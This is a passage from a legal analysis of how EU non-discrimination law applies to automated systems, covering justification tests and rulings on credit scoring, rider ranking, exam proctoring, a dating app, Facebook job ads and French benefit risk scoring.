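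Cost alone cannot justify discrimination either. In *Helga Kutz-Bauer v Freie und Hansestadt Hamburg* (2003), a scheme let older public employees reduce their hours, but excluded anyone who could already draw a full state pension. The exclusion applied to women from the age of 60 but to most men only from 65. The scheme's defenders argued that it freed jobs for the unemployed and that including these women would burden public funds. The Court rejected the first argument as a generalisation and the second because budgetary considerations cannot justify sex discrimination.

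The Court of Justice of the European Union (2003) repeated that budgets cannot justify discrimination in *Steinicke*, which concerned a similar scheme open only to people who had recently worked full-time. It added that a rule likely to deter older employees from the scheme was hardly a suitable way to free jobs. In *Roks and others v Bestuur van de Bedrijfsvereniging voor de Gezondheid* (1994), a Dutch social security case, the Court had explained that if budgets could justify discrimination, the right to equal treatment would depend on the state of each country's finances.

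The Court applied the same principle to employers in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), but the principle is less strict than it sounds. In *Jorgensen v Foreningen Speciallaeger and another* (2000), a Danish rheumatologist challenged a cap on the fees of practices with a low turnover. She attributed her own low turnover to her domestic responsibilities. The Court repeated that budgets are no justification in themselves, but accepted that sound management of spending on specialist care could be a legitimate aim. An employer that argues only that its software is cheaper than recruiters will therefore probably lose. It has a better argument if it says that it must shortlist 2,000 applicants quickly enough to avoid leaving the post empty for months, though it must then show why it needs this particular software.

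The Court has been more generous to employers about length of service. In *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006), a British inspector earned £35,129 a year while four men in the same pay band earned between £39,125 and £44,183. The men had served longer, as men at the agency generally had. The Court held that an employer may normally reward length of service without special proof, because experience generally helps people do their work better. But if the worker produces evidence that raises "serious doubts" about this for her job, the employer must prove that it is true of that job. The employer need not prove that each individual improved with experience, at least where it bases pay on an evaluation of the jobs. In *Wilson v Health and Safety Executive* (2009), another claim against the same agency, the English Court of Appeal accepted that *Cadman* can oblige an employer to justify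 its use of length of service, and dismissed the agency's appeal.

A company might argue that a model's score deserves similar treatment, but the comparison is weak. People generally understand roughly why experience helps, but there is no general rule that people who score 71 work better than people who score 69. A software supplier's assurance that its customers hire better staff resembles the generalisations in *Seymour-Smith*. Under *Cadman*, though, it should still be enough for the company to show that the score works for the kind of job in question, without proving that it was right about the claimant.

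In *Danfoss*, the Court considered it inconceivable that women's work should be generally worse than men's. If a criterion of quality systematically disadvantaged women, the employer must have misused it and could not justify it. The same reasoning applies to scores meant to measure general quality, most strongly when they rate existing staff who do equal work. It applies less fully to recruitment, because applicants for one post can differ in their qualifications.

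### The genuine need in *WABE*

If WABE had applied its ban to everyone, the ban could still be indirect discrimination against employees whose religion requires particular clothing. The Court had already accepted in 2017 that a private employer may want to appear neutral to its customers. EU Law Analysis (2021) describes *WABE* as slightly tightening that position, because a "mere desire" for neutrality is no longer enough and the employer must show a genuine need.

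The operative part of the judgment, reproduced in Law & Religion UK's *Hijabs and employment in the CJEU*, allows a court to consider customers' legitimate wishes and the harm the employer would suffer without the policy. The employer must pursue the policy consistently and systematically, and limit the ban to what is strictly necessary given the actual scale and severity of that harm. Parents' wish for neutral carers could count as legitimate, unlike the garage-door customers' refusal in *Feryn* to let immigrants into their homes.

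Müller, a chain of shops, had difficulty showing that its policy was consistent because it banned only "conspicuous, large-sized" signs, which it said was to avoid conflicts among its staff. If visible signs damage neutrality, small ones do too, so limiting the ban to large signs undermines its justification. The result may also vary between countries because national courts may take account of national rules that protect religious freedom better, as the Court's press release on the ruling confirms.

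An employer that uses a screening tool can also fail on consistency. If it rejects everybody who scores below 70 but lets managers invite acquaintances whatever their score, it will struggle to argue that nobody below 70 can do the job. To show a genuine need, the employer should also be able to say what went wrong before it had the tool, for example how many recruits left within their first year.

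### Whether accurate prediction is an aim

A model's accuracy, which companies often cite in its defence, is better understood as a quality of the means than as the aim. The aim is to hire people who will do the work well or to lend to people who will repay, and a prediction contributes to that aim only if it predicts the right thing. High accuracy at predicting whom past recruiters invited to interview is little evidence that a model can identify who would have done the work well.

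The outcome a model predicts may itself reflect prejudice. Suppose a cleaning platform gives the most work to cleaners whom its model expects to receive five stars, and customers give immigrant cleaners lower ratings for the same work. If the platform says that it is only responding to what customers want, it is offering the excuse that failed in *Feryn*. Even if the model predicts the ratings perfectly, the platform would have to show that the ratings measure the quality of the cleaning, perhaps by comparing them with inspections.

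The law does not require a perfect indicator of future performance. That would be an impossible standard, since no employer can observe future performance and every recruitment method relies on something that indicates it. *Cadman* allows length of service, a crude indicator. But the Court could explain why length of service was connected with the work, and a company should be able to do the same for its model, or at least show the connection in data about its own staff.

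### Accuracy for the protected group

A tool can have a high average accuracy but perform poorly for the people who complain. Suppose 900 majority and 100 minority applicants apply, and a tool judges 90% of the former and 60% of the latter correctly. Its overall accuracy is 87% (870 of 1,000 people). If 60 of the minority applicants are unsuitable, rejecting all 100 without assessing them would have been just as accurate for that group. The tool hardly serves the company's aim for these applicants, so it is doubtful that it is an appropriate means of choosing among them.

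No court or directive has set a minimum accuracy, and Weerts and colleagues note that the law gives no concrete guidelines on when a means is necessary. A sensible benchmark is the method the company would otherwise use. If structured interviews are accurate for 75% of minority applicants, a tool that is accurate for only 60% is hard to defend. If recruiters are also right about only 60%, the company has a better case, though it still has to explain why the tool disadvantages the group more than the recruiters would.

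A firm that selects applicants by score must justify the cut-off as well as the use of the score. Higher scores may predict better driving up to a score of 60 but not above it. A firm that rejects everyone below 70 then has a reason to use the score but no reason to reject applicants who score between 60 and 70, and many of the women it rejected may be in that range.

### Models with a smaller gap

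Developers can usually train many models that are almost equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose a company tests three models on 2,000 past applicants and knows how well each applicant would have done the job, which is seldom possible in practice.

| Model | Correct decisions | Men passed | Women passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,680 of 2,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
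| B | 1,676 of 2,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 360 of 1,000 |
| C | 1,620 of 2,000 | 390 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 |

The company will struggle to show that using model A was necessary, because model B passes 60 more women and makes only four more mistakes, a difference that another sample of applicants could easily reverse. Model C is harder to assess because it has equal pass rates but makes 60 fewer correct decisions. Since C is less effective, the company may still be able to show that using A or B was necessary when compared with it. A court could then weigh the remaining harm against the benefit, as the Court of Justice told the Sofia court to do in *CHEZ*, although Tobler notes that judges rarely take this last step.

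The directives do not expressly require a company to look for a less discriminatory model, but the company must prove that its own model is necessary. If it never compared that model with any other, it has no evidence of this. It cannot be expected to prove that no better model exists, because the number of possible models is practically unlimited. A workable division of the burden would be for the company to show which alternatives it tried and why it rejected them, and for the claimant to name any others, which the company must then answer. In *CHEZ*, for example, the equality body reported that other electricity distributors had moved their raised meters back down.

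American law places this burden on employees, who must identify a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2023) argues that companies should still have to search for one, since they have the data and can train alternatives cheaply. Few claimants could train an alternative like model B themselves. The argument is stronger in the EU, where the respondent already bears the burden.

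A man whom model A would have passed but model B rejects may complain that the company chose B because of sex. He can point out that, under *CHEZ*, the reason for adopting a measure matters. But if his argument succeeded, any employer that replaced an indirectly discriminatory rule with a fairer one would directly discriminate against the people who had benefited from the old rule. Model B also gives him the same score as it would give a woman with the same application.

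### *Test-Achats* and predictions from group statistics

Women live longer than men on average, and men cause serious road accidents more often. Insurers used to set their prices accordingly. Directive 2004/113 ended this in principle, but Article 5(2) let member states keep proportionate price differences if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining risk factor. Belgium used this option for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it.

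The Council, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women were not in comparable situations because their risks differed. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the measure, and that the directive treated the two sexes as comparable because it aimed at equal premiums. An exemption without a time limit worked against that aim, so the Court declared the exemption in Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012. It did not rule out using statistics to justify a difference between men and women in other cases.

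Advocate General Kokott's opinion in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010) had gone much further. She accepted that insurers must assess risks by group, because they cannot predict an individual's future. But she argued that they may not group people by sex, just as they could not set health premiums by skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it. Life expectancy also depends on work, diet, smoking and sport, and she saw sex as a convenient substitute for these factors, which are harder to record. In her view, neither the difficulty of recording them nor the prospect of higher premiums for some customers justified using sex.

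The Court moved closer to her view in *X* (2014), a Finnish case about compensation for an accident at work. Finland used different life expectancies for men and women to calculate lump sums. The Court objected that this generalisation was likely to lead to discrimination, since a particular woman may not outlive a man of the same age in a comparable situation.

Together these rulings leave little room for using sex as an input to a pricing model, however accurate the model is. The dispute is about models without that input. A supporter of extending the reasoning can argue that every such model does what Kokott criticised, because it judges a person by the average behaviour of similar people and prefers data that are easy to collect. The woman with a two-year career break may be an excellent driver, whatever the average for similar people. If the model's variables together reveal sex, the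 insurer or employer has also merely replaced one substitute with another.

But Kokott herself considered group assessment legitimate and objected only to groups defined by a characteristic that people cannot change or control. The legislature has made indirect discrimination justifiable, and a ban on all inferences from group averages would abolish that defence, forbid the reasoning that the Court approved in *Cadman*, and end insurance pricing. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), issued after the judgment, insurers may use factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right, such as the size of a car's engine.

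The Commission's distinction is also the best limit for models, and statistics can help to apply it. Suppose women make 6 insurance claims per 100 drivers and men make 10, and holding a cosmetics shop's loyalty card makes no difference to claims within either sex. If 90% of card holders and 10% of other drivers are women, card holders will make 6.4 claims per 100 and the others 9.6. A model without data on the drivers' sex will give card holders a discount, which is in effect a price difference by sex.

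If the developer includes sex in the training data, the model will learn that the card does not help predict claims. The insurer can then give every customer the same average value for sex when it sets prices. If there are equal numbers of men and women, everyone pays for 8 claims per 100. Under the Commission's guidelines, insurers may hold data on sex for internal purposes, as long as individual prices do not differ because of it. The same correction for ethnic origin or religion would require sensitive data that few companies are allowed to collect.

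## Rulings on companies' automated systems

Few complaints about companies' automated systems have led to a ruling in the EU. *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026), a set of training slides, lists six European examples, of which two concern public authorities and one is an experiment. The other three are a Finnish credit score, an Italian ranking of delivery riders and a Dutch university's exam software. There are also rulings on a dating app and on Facebook's job advertisements. The company's rules were known in the Finnish and Italian cases, but in the exam software, dating app and Facebook cases the complainants could see only how the system affected people.

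### Svea Ekonomi's credit scores

In 2015 a Finnish man tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi refused him. He had no record of unpaid debts, and the company had not looked at his income. Its system awarded points for sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence, according to how often people in each group failed to pay. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

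The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a Finnish equality body, took his complaint to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The decisive evidence was the company's own account of its scoring, which showed that the man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker and all his other details had been the same. Testers use staged applications to try to produce this comparison. Because the scoring rules already provided it, the tribunal hardly needed a presumption of discrimination.

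Svea Ekonomi defended the method as a statistical assessment of credit risk. In decision 216/2017, issued in March 2018, the tribunal objected that the company had judged the man by other people's payment records instead of his own finances. It found direct discrimination on several grounds, prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable if the company continued. The decision is binding, but companies can challenge such decisions in the administrative courts.

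EU law alone would have covered only part of this case. Directive 2004/113 forbids using sex to decide who gets a loan, but the claims about age, language and residence depended on Finland's broader statute.

The tribunal's demand for an individual assessment makes more sense if read narrowly, so that a lender may judge applicants by their income and payment history but not by their sex or mother tongue. Taken literally, it would outlaw every credit score, just as a ban on all inferences from group averages would end insurance pricing. On the narrow reading, the decision applies to lending what the Court of Justice decided about insurance in *Test-Achats*.

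### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their sessions in an app. Bookings opened each Monday at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00, and riders with better statistics could book earlier. The statistics were the rider's reliability, which fell when the rider missed a booked session without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, and how often the rider worked at the busiest times of the weekend.

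Three trade unions sued in Bologna, arguing that a rider who joined a strike at short notice lost points just as one who had overslept did. The court accepted without statistics that such a rule could disadvantage riders who strike, and it did not require the unions to identify a rider who had lost work. The rule was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, as the height requirement for Greek police cadets was in *Kalliri*.

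Deliveroo answered that it no longer used the booking system and that riders had also been able to work without booking. It did not explain in detail how its algorithm calculated the statistics, and the court held this against the company. The judge also noted that Deliveroo did not penalise riders who missed a session because of an injury on the previous shift or a fault in the platform. The company could evidently consider the reason for an absence, so it had chosen to ignore strikes, illness and the needs of a child.

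On 31 December 2020 the court found indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling.

The Bologna ruling is harder to rely on elsewhere because the court treated trade union activity as a form of personal belief under Italian law. In *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the words "religion or belief" in Directive 2000/78 do not cover trade union beliefs. Lütz instead presents the case as indirect sex discrimination against riders who refuse a shift for family reasons, since women do most of the caring. The Bologna court did not decide on that basis, but the argument would fit EU law better. Riders with a disability that causes sudden absences could also rely on the reasoning in *HK Danmark*.

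### Exam software at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam

During the pandemic, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam used Proctorio, a program that watches students through their webcams while they take exams at home. It had to detect a student's face before the exam could begin. Robin Pocornie, a Black student, reported that the program repeatedly failed to find her face or told her that the room was too dark. She eventually took exams with a lamp shining in her face.

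She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, whose rulings are not binding. She relied on her own experience and on academic research showing that face detection software generally performs worse on darker skin. She had no access to the program and no figures on other students. In December 2022 the Institute held in an interim ruling that her evidence was enough for a presumption of indirect racial discrimination. She was the first complainant to raise a presumption of algorithmic discrimination before the Institute.

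At that stage, the university relied mainly on what its supplier had told it about the software. The Institute did not accept this and gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence. The university then had the log data from her exams analysed and compared with other students' data. In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the data did not show a link between her difficulties and her skin colour, because the difficulties could have had other causes, such as an unstable internet connection. It held that the university had rebutted the presumption, but criticised its careless handling of her complaint.

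The two rulings show that a claimant can raise a presumption of discrimination with little evidence, but that rebutting it takes specific evidence. General research, which would be weak evidence on its own, was enough when combined with a detailed account of one person's problems. The university could not rebut the presumption with the supplier's general assurances. It succeeded with records of the claimant's own sessions, and would probably have lost if it had deleted those logs.

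The result does little to establish whether the program works equally well for everyone. Log data from one student's exams can show that she was not harmed, but a claim of indirect discrimination also concerns the effect on a group. To measure that effect, the university would have had to compare darker-skinned and lighter-skinned students' sessions, which it could not do because it had no record of skin colour. The Institute noted that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other cases. Lütz's slides state that the program worked less well on dark skin, which goes further than the final ruling.

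### Breeze's request for a ruling on itself

Breeze is a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. It has no chat function. Breeze asks two users who like each other's profiles to choose a time and a bar, and charges them for the match. Each user sees only a handful of profiles a day, which an algorithm selects using profile texts and earlier likes. According to de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, this matters because Breeze users depend on the algorithm's few choices, whereas users of other apps can reject suggestions until somebody suitable appears.

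Breeze asked the Institute for a ruling on its own app, although nobody had complained to the Institute. Some users had said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity, and the company's own check suggested that the app probably showed dark-skinned users less often. The algorithm favours profiles with a high predicted chance of a match. Most users are light-skinned, and the company assumed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, so it expected dark-skinned users to receive fewer likes and therefore be shown less often.

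Showing only the top profiles can turn a small difference in predicted chances into a large difference in who is shown. Suppose the algorithm predicts a 12% chance of a match for one group of profiles and 10% for another, and shows each user the five highest. The second group's chance is only a sixth lower, but if at least five profiles from the first group are always available, the app will never show the second group.

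The Institute accepted Breeze's account in decision 2023-82 of 6 September 2023. Breeze's users are free to prefer dates of a particular ethnicity, but a company must not give people worse access to its service because of their ethnic origin. The Institute read "access" broadly, so an app that works considerably less well for dark-skinned users gives them worse access.

The Institute ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm had no information on ethnicity and could not use the photographs. The practice was therefore apparently neutral, but it disadvantaged dark-skinned users. The Institute did not examine whether likes and profile texts together acted as a proxy for ethnic origin, which could have led it to reconsider direct discrimination.

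Breeze offered no justification for the effect. The Institute concluded that Breeze was allowed, and also obliged, to prevent it. Correcting the algorithm would not count as positive action, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one. This helps companies that fear claims from users who benefited from the old algorithm.

The decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because no opposing party challenged the facts. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the Institute cited no research for the assumptions it accepted. They find these assumptions plausible, because studies of online dating in the United States and Europe report such preferences and recommender systems are known to favour what is already popular. Discrimination would have been much harder to prove on the same material if the company had denied everything. Breeze also does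 not ask its users about their ethnicity, so it would have difficulty checking whether a correction worked.

### Who saw Facebook's job advertisements

The evidence against Meta, Facebook's owner, came from outsiders who bought advertisements. In the experiments for *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the campaign organisation Global Witness specified only that viewers must be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. It chose a setting under which Facebook's algorithm shows an advertisement to the people it predicts are most likely to click on the link.

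The organisation placed real job advertisements in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It took the numbers of men and women who saw them from Facebook's tool for advertisers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. The table combines the results of this test, as Ekklesia published them, with those of an earlier British test by Global Witness. The last column is calculated on the assumption that as many men as women could have seen the advertisement.

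| Place and year | Job advertised | Who saw it | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men | Men 24 times as likely |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women | Women 19 times as likely |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men | Men 3 times as likely |
| Six countries, 2023 | Mechanic | 90.9% men | Men 10 times as likely |
| Six countries, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women | Women 3.7 times as likely |
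| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women | Women 32 times as likely |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men | Men 3.8 times as likely |
| France, 2023 | Psychologist | 88% women | Women 7 times as likely |
| France, 2023 | Pilot | 75% men | Men 3 times as likely |

The assumption is necessary because the test recorded who saw the advertisements but not the pool of users who could have seen them, which a comparison like the one in *Seymour-Smith* requires. If 60% of Facebook's users were men, a man would be nearly seven times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advertisement, instead of ten times. The pool would have to be extremely lopsided to explain the figures, and even then it could not explain why mostly women saw the advertisement for one job and mostly men saw the advertisement for another.

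Other organisations found the same pattern. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that an advertisement for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women. AlgorithmWatch then ran several versions in France, including one with only the feminine word for a driver and one with a picture of cosmetics, to find out which features affected who the system showed the advertisement to. By varying one element at a time, a complainant can learn something about a system without seeing its code.

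A company could attribute such results to advertising prices rather than stereotypes. *Algorithmic Bias* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it because advertisers compete for young women and pay more to reach them, so an algorithm that minimises cost shows it to more men. Price alone cannot explain Global Witness's results, though, because women would then be under-represented for every job, and they made up 97% of the people who saw the receptionist advertisement.

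Differences in how often men and women click are a more likely cause. Suppose 6% of men and 2% of women would click on an advertisement for a mechanic's job. Showing it to 5,000 men and 5,000 women would produce 400 clicks, while showing it to 10,000 men would produce 600. An algorithm that maximises clicks would therefore show it only to men, and the 100 women who would have clicked would never learn about the job.

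### The Dutch decision of 2025

On 12 June 2023 Global Witness and women's rights organisations complained about Meta to the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France, and asked both countries' data protection authorities to investigate. The Dutch petition alleged discrimination on grounds of sex and age, and described Meta's algorithm as a black box because its workings are not public (summarised in Prakken d'Oliveira, *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*).

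The Institute gave its ruling, number 2025-17, on 18 February 2025. According to the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute classified displaying job advertisements on Facebook as a service, so Meta's Irish subsidiary, as the provider, had to comply with Dutch equal treatment law. The Institute accepted that the experiments raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination.

Meta had long maintained that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by sex, a restriction that applies in the Netherlands and France. This did not address the point, because Global Witness had not targeted anybody. The Institute noted that Meta "has acknowledged that the gender data point can be part of the algorithm", as quoted in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Meta had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping.

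MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains the concern that an algorithm which learns from clicks can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far this happens and to take measures against it, and that Meta had not shown that it did so. The directives do not expressly impose this duty, but a company that has never measured its system's effect on women has little evidence to rebut a presumption of discrimination. Meta cannot easily plead a lack of data on users' sex, since the complainants relied on figures from its own advertising tool.

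The Institute's reason for calling this indirect discrimination is less clear. If the algorithm uses a person's sex to decide whether to show her a vacancy, the treatment resembles that of the Finnish borrower. The complainants could not prove how much weight the algorithm gave to sex, and Meta conceded only that it "can be part" of the calculation. The classification did not affect the result because Meta failed to justify the practice. It would matter in a later case, where a platform might argue that showing advertisements to people likely to click serves advertisers' legitimate interests.

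Even under the indirect test, that argument would face two obstacles. *Feryn* suggests that the preferences of others are a poor excuse for closing jobs to a group, and Meta has already changed its system in the United States. To settle a lawsuit by the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, it agreed to develop a system that reduces such disparities. Dotto reports that the company has modified its US algorithm for housing, employment and credit advertisements. A respondent that uses a less harmful method in one country will struggle to show that a more harmful one is necessary in another.

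The ruling's legal basis may not work in other member states, because Directive 2004/113 excludes employment matters and the content of media and advertising. Complainants there might do better to rely on Directive 2006/54, which covers conditions for access to employment. Someone who never sees a vacancy is kept from applying at least as effectively as the people deterred in *Feryn*.

Employers may be responsible as well. *The use of algorithms for recruitment and selection*, by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, summarises a 2022 survey of 896 Dutch employers, 96% of whom advertised vacancies through social media or online recruitment platforms. Employers were often unaware that some groups might never see the vacancies. The Institute advised employers to use several channels, including a public job board. If a garage recruits only through Facebook, a woman could challenge that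 choice of channel as a discriminatory practice.

### The French decision and what followed

The Défenseur des droits, the French equality body, decided the parallel complaint on 10 October 2025. It relied on the same series of experiments, which Global Witness had submitted with Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. In the decision, as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, it found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and is indirect discrimination. Treatment "because of" sex usually describes direct discrimination, so the French decision leaves the same question open as the Dutch one.

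The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the display of job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave them three months. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was considering its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

Neither decision binds Meta. The Défenseur can order a company to follow a recommendation and publish a special report if the company refuses, but it cannot impose a fine. It can also submit its view to a court that hears a related claim. In the Netherlands, a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the complainants sued, according to experts Dotto consulted. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told her that the data protection regulator could also impose fines or order changes to the algorithm. MediaLaws reports that the Dutch complainants were considering further steps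 and were willing to work with Meta on a fairer system.

The consequences for the companies differed widely. Deliveroo had to pay €50,000 over a booking system that it had used in one country and already abandoned, and Svea Ekonomi risked having to pay €100,000. Meta, whose algorithm distributes job vacancies across the continent, received only a recommendation. The European Commission reported in July 2026 that effective sanctions are lacking for discrimination, including by automated systems, against large groups of people who cannot be identified. Only Latvia, Portugal and Spain saw a need to adapt their sanctions to algorithmic decisions.

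The Court of Justice has given less direct guidance than these national bodies. Lütz's slides of April 2026 list seven of its judgments as relevant to algorithmic discrimination, including *Meister*, *CHEZ* and *SCHUFA*, but none of them decided a discrimination claim against a company's automated system. The slides also mention a newer reference, C-806/24, in connection with the right to an explanation under the AI Act. National bodies have therefore applied the older case law by analogy, and a higher court could correct them on points such as the line between direct and indirect discrimination.

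### Which evidence moved the burden

None of the complainants in these cases examined the model itself. Some had the company's rules, and the others compared what the system did with what it should have done. Outside tests like those of Global Witness remain unusual. The European Commission found that 16 member states allow situation testing as proof of discrimination, but that it is rarely used on digital systems.

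| Ruling | Evidence against the system | Effect on the burden of proof | The respondent's answer | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi, Finland, 2018 | The company's scoring rules, under which a woman with the same details would have received credit | Hardly needed, since the rules showed direct discrimination | Payment statistics about groups; rejected | Yes |
| Deliveroo, Italy, 2020 | Ranking rules that ignored the reason for most absences | Moved without statistics | No full account of how the algorithm worked | Yes |
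| Vrije Universiteit, interim, 2022 | One student's login problems and research on similar software | Moved | The supplier's assurances; insufficient | No |
| Vrije Universiteit, final, 2023 | The same | Rebutted | Log data from the student's own exams | No |
| Breeze, Netherlands, 2023 | The company's own suspicion, based on a user survey and an internal check | Not contested | No justification offered | No |
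| Meta, Netherlands, 2025 | Untargeted job advertisements that reached mostly one sex | Moved | Limits on advertisers' targeting; no proof that it monitored its algorithm | No |
| Meta, France, 2025 | The same series of experiments | Discrimination found | Disagreement with the decision | No |

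## Risk scoring by public authorities

Benefit funds, tax offices and student-finance agencies pay out money largely based on what people declare, and they cannot examine every file. Many therefore calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely a file is to contain an error or fraud, and examine the files with the highest scores. Unlike the lender that turned away the Finnish borrower, the authority has not refused anything at this stage. A claimant must first persuade a court that being checked is itself a disadvantage, and she often has to look beyond the directives for a law that prohibits discrimination in choosing whom to check.

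### Legal grounds against state scoring

Directive 2000/43 covers social protection and education, so it applies to benefit checks that disadvantage an ethnic group. The sex equality rules are narrower. Directive 79/7 covers state schemes for sickness, invalidity, old age, accidents at work and unemployment, but excludes most family benefits. In *Smithson* and *Jackson and Cresswell* (both 1992), the Court of Justice held that it does not cover housing benefit or general income support either. If a benefits fund checks a single mother more often because she is a woman, she may therefore have no directive to rely on. No directive protects disabled people against such checks. Other legal grounds are available, but all have limits.

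| Legal ground | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 21, and European Convention, Article 14 | Open lists of grounds | The Charter applies only within EU law, the Convention's ban only alongside its other rights |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A general ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects, whether or not they discriminate | The score must count as a decision, and national law may allow exceptions |
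| National law | Often more grounds; France's 2008 anti-discrimination act includes family situation and economic vulnerability | Differs from state to state |

A claim can also succeed without proof of discrimination. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined data from several Dutch authorities to find likely fraudsters. Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the national constitution, so the court applied the Convention's right to respect for private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, and the court held that legislation allowing such an opaque system did not strike a fair balance between privacy and the fight against fraud. The court mentioned a risk of discrimination because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, but it did not have to decide whether discrimination had occurred.

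### How the French fund calculates a score

France's national family-benefits fund, Cnaf, pays family, housing, disability and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households. The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that every month Cnaf's system analyses the data of more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores.

The current version of the model dates from January 2026. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), it predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Cnaf built it from 12,000 files that officials had checked at random, of which 18% contained such an overpayment. Random selection avoids a common fault of fraud models, which learn from past checks and so find more cases among the people whom officials already suspected.

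The model is a logistic regression. Each feature of a household multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number, called an odds ratio. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, its last brief in the lawsuit described below, lists many of these numbers. Suppose a household has a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.11). Receiving more than €250 a month of the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for low earners, multiplies the odds by 2.7, and having a child over 19 multiplies them by 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.45 and the risk to 31%. If the household instead earned twice the minimum wage, its odds would halve from 0.11 and its risk would be about 5%.

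Cnaf left out sex, address, nationality, records of earlier checks and data on how often people logged in to its website. It kept sensitive variables only where the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments, as they can for children's ages. It considered variables for the receipt of disability benefits, but the statistical selection excluded them.

The local offices give their inspectors lists of files ranked from highest to lowest score. In 2024, under the previous model from 2018, this led to 166,000 checks. About a third were home visits and the rest were document reviews.

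### Whether a check is a disadvantage

Cnaf told the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that a check "simply exposes" people to having to answer an inspector's questions. The claimants replied, in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, that a visiting inspector may read any document in the home, question the neighbours and count the toothbrushes in the bathroom. In observations submitted to the court in October 2025, the Défenseur des droits described checks as a source of anxiety and an intrusion into private life, and said they can stigmatise people by placing them under suspicion.

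The claimants have the better argument. The Court of Justice counted stigma as part of the unfavourable treatment in *CHEZ*, and in *Slagelse* it accepted that a greater risk of losing one's home could amount to such treatment. Identity checks are similar, since the European Court of Human Rights examined the complaint in *Wa Baile* even though the police had let the man go.

Cnaf's scoring model is designed to detect only overpayments. Cnaf justifies this by estimating that 90% of underpayments correct themselves within two years, compared with only 40% of overpayments. It can also argue that a check may help a household, because underpayments make up a quarter of the money that its checks correct. But a household with a high score still faces a check designed to find money that it owes.

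Whether the score is an automated decision under the GDPR is a separate question, which after *SCHUFA* depends on how strongly the inspectors draw on it. Cnaf points out that 37% of the files scoring 0.9 or more go unchecked for at least a year. The claimants answer that the share checked rises steadily with the score, from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for the highest. Cnaf's ethics committee, which includes outside experts and associations, set up a working group on the model. The group's minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (Cnaf, 2025), acknowledge a real risk that a court would treat the score as a decision, and record that inspectors check nearly all of the top 1%.

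### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations began case no. 498440 in October 2024 by filing La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), asking the court to make Cnaf abandon the scoring. Ten more have since joined. Their main discrimination claim is for indirect discrimination and rests on a study that Cnaf's own statisticians prepared for the ethics committee. In 2024, single-parent families were 16% of claimant households but 49% of those checked because of their score. The corresponding figures were 8% and 23% for households consisting of one foreign national, and 13% and 51% for recipients of the minimum income.

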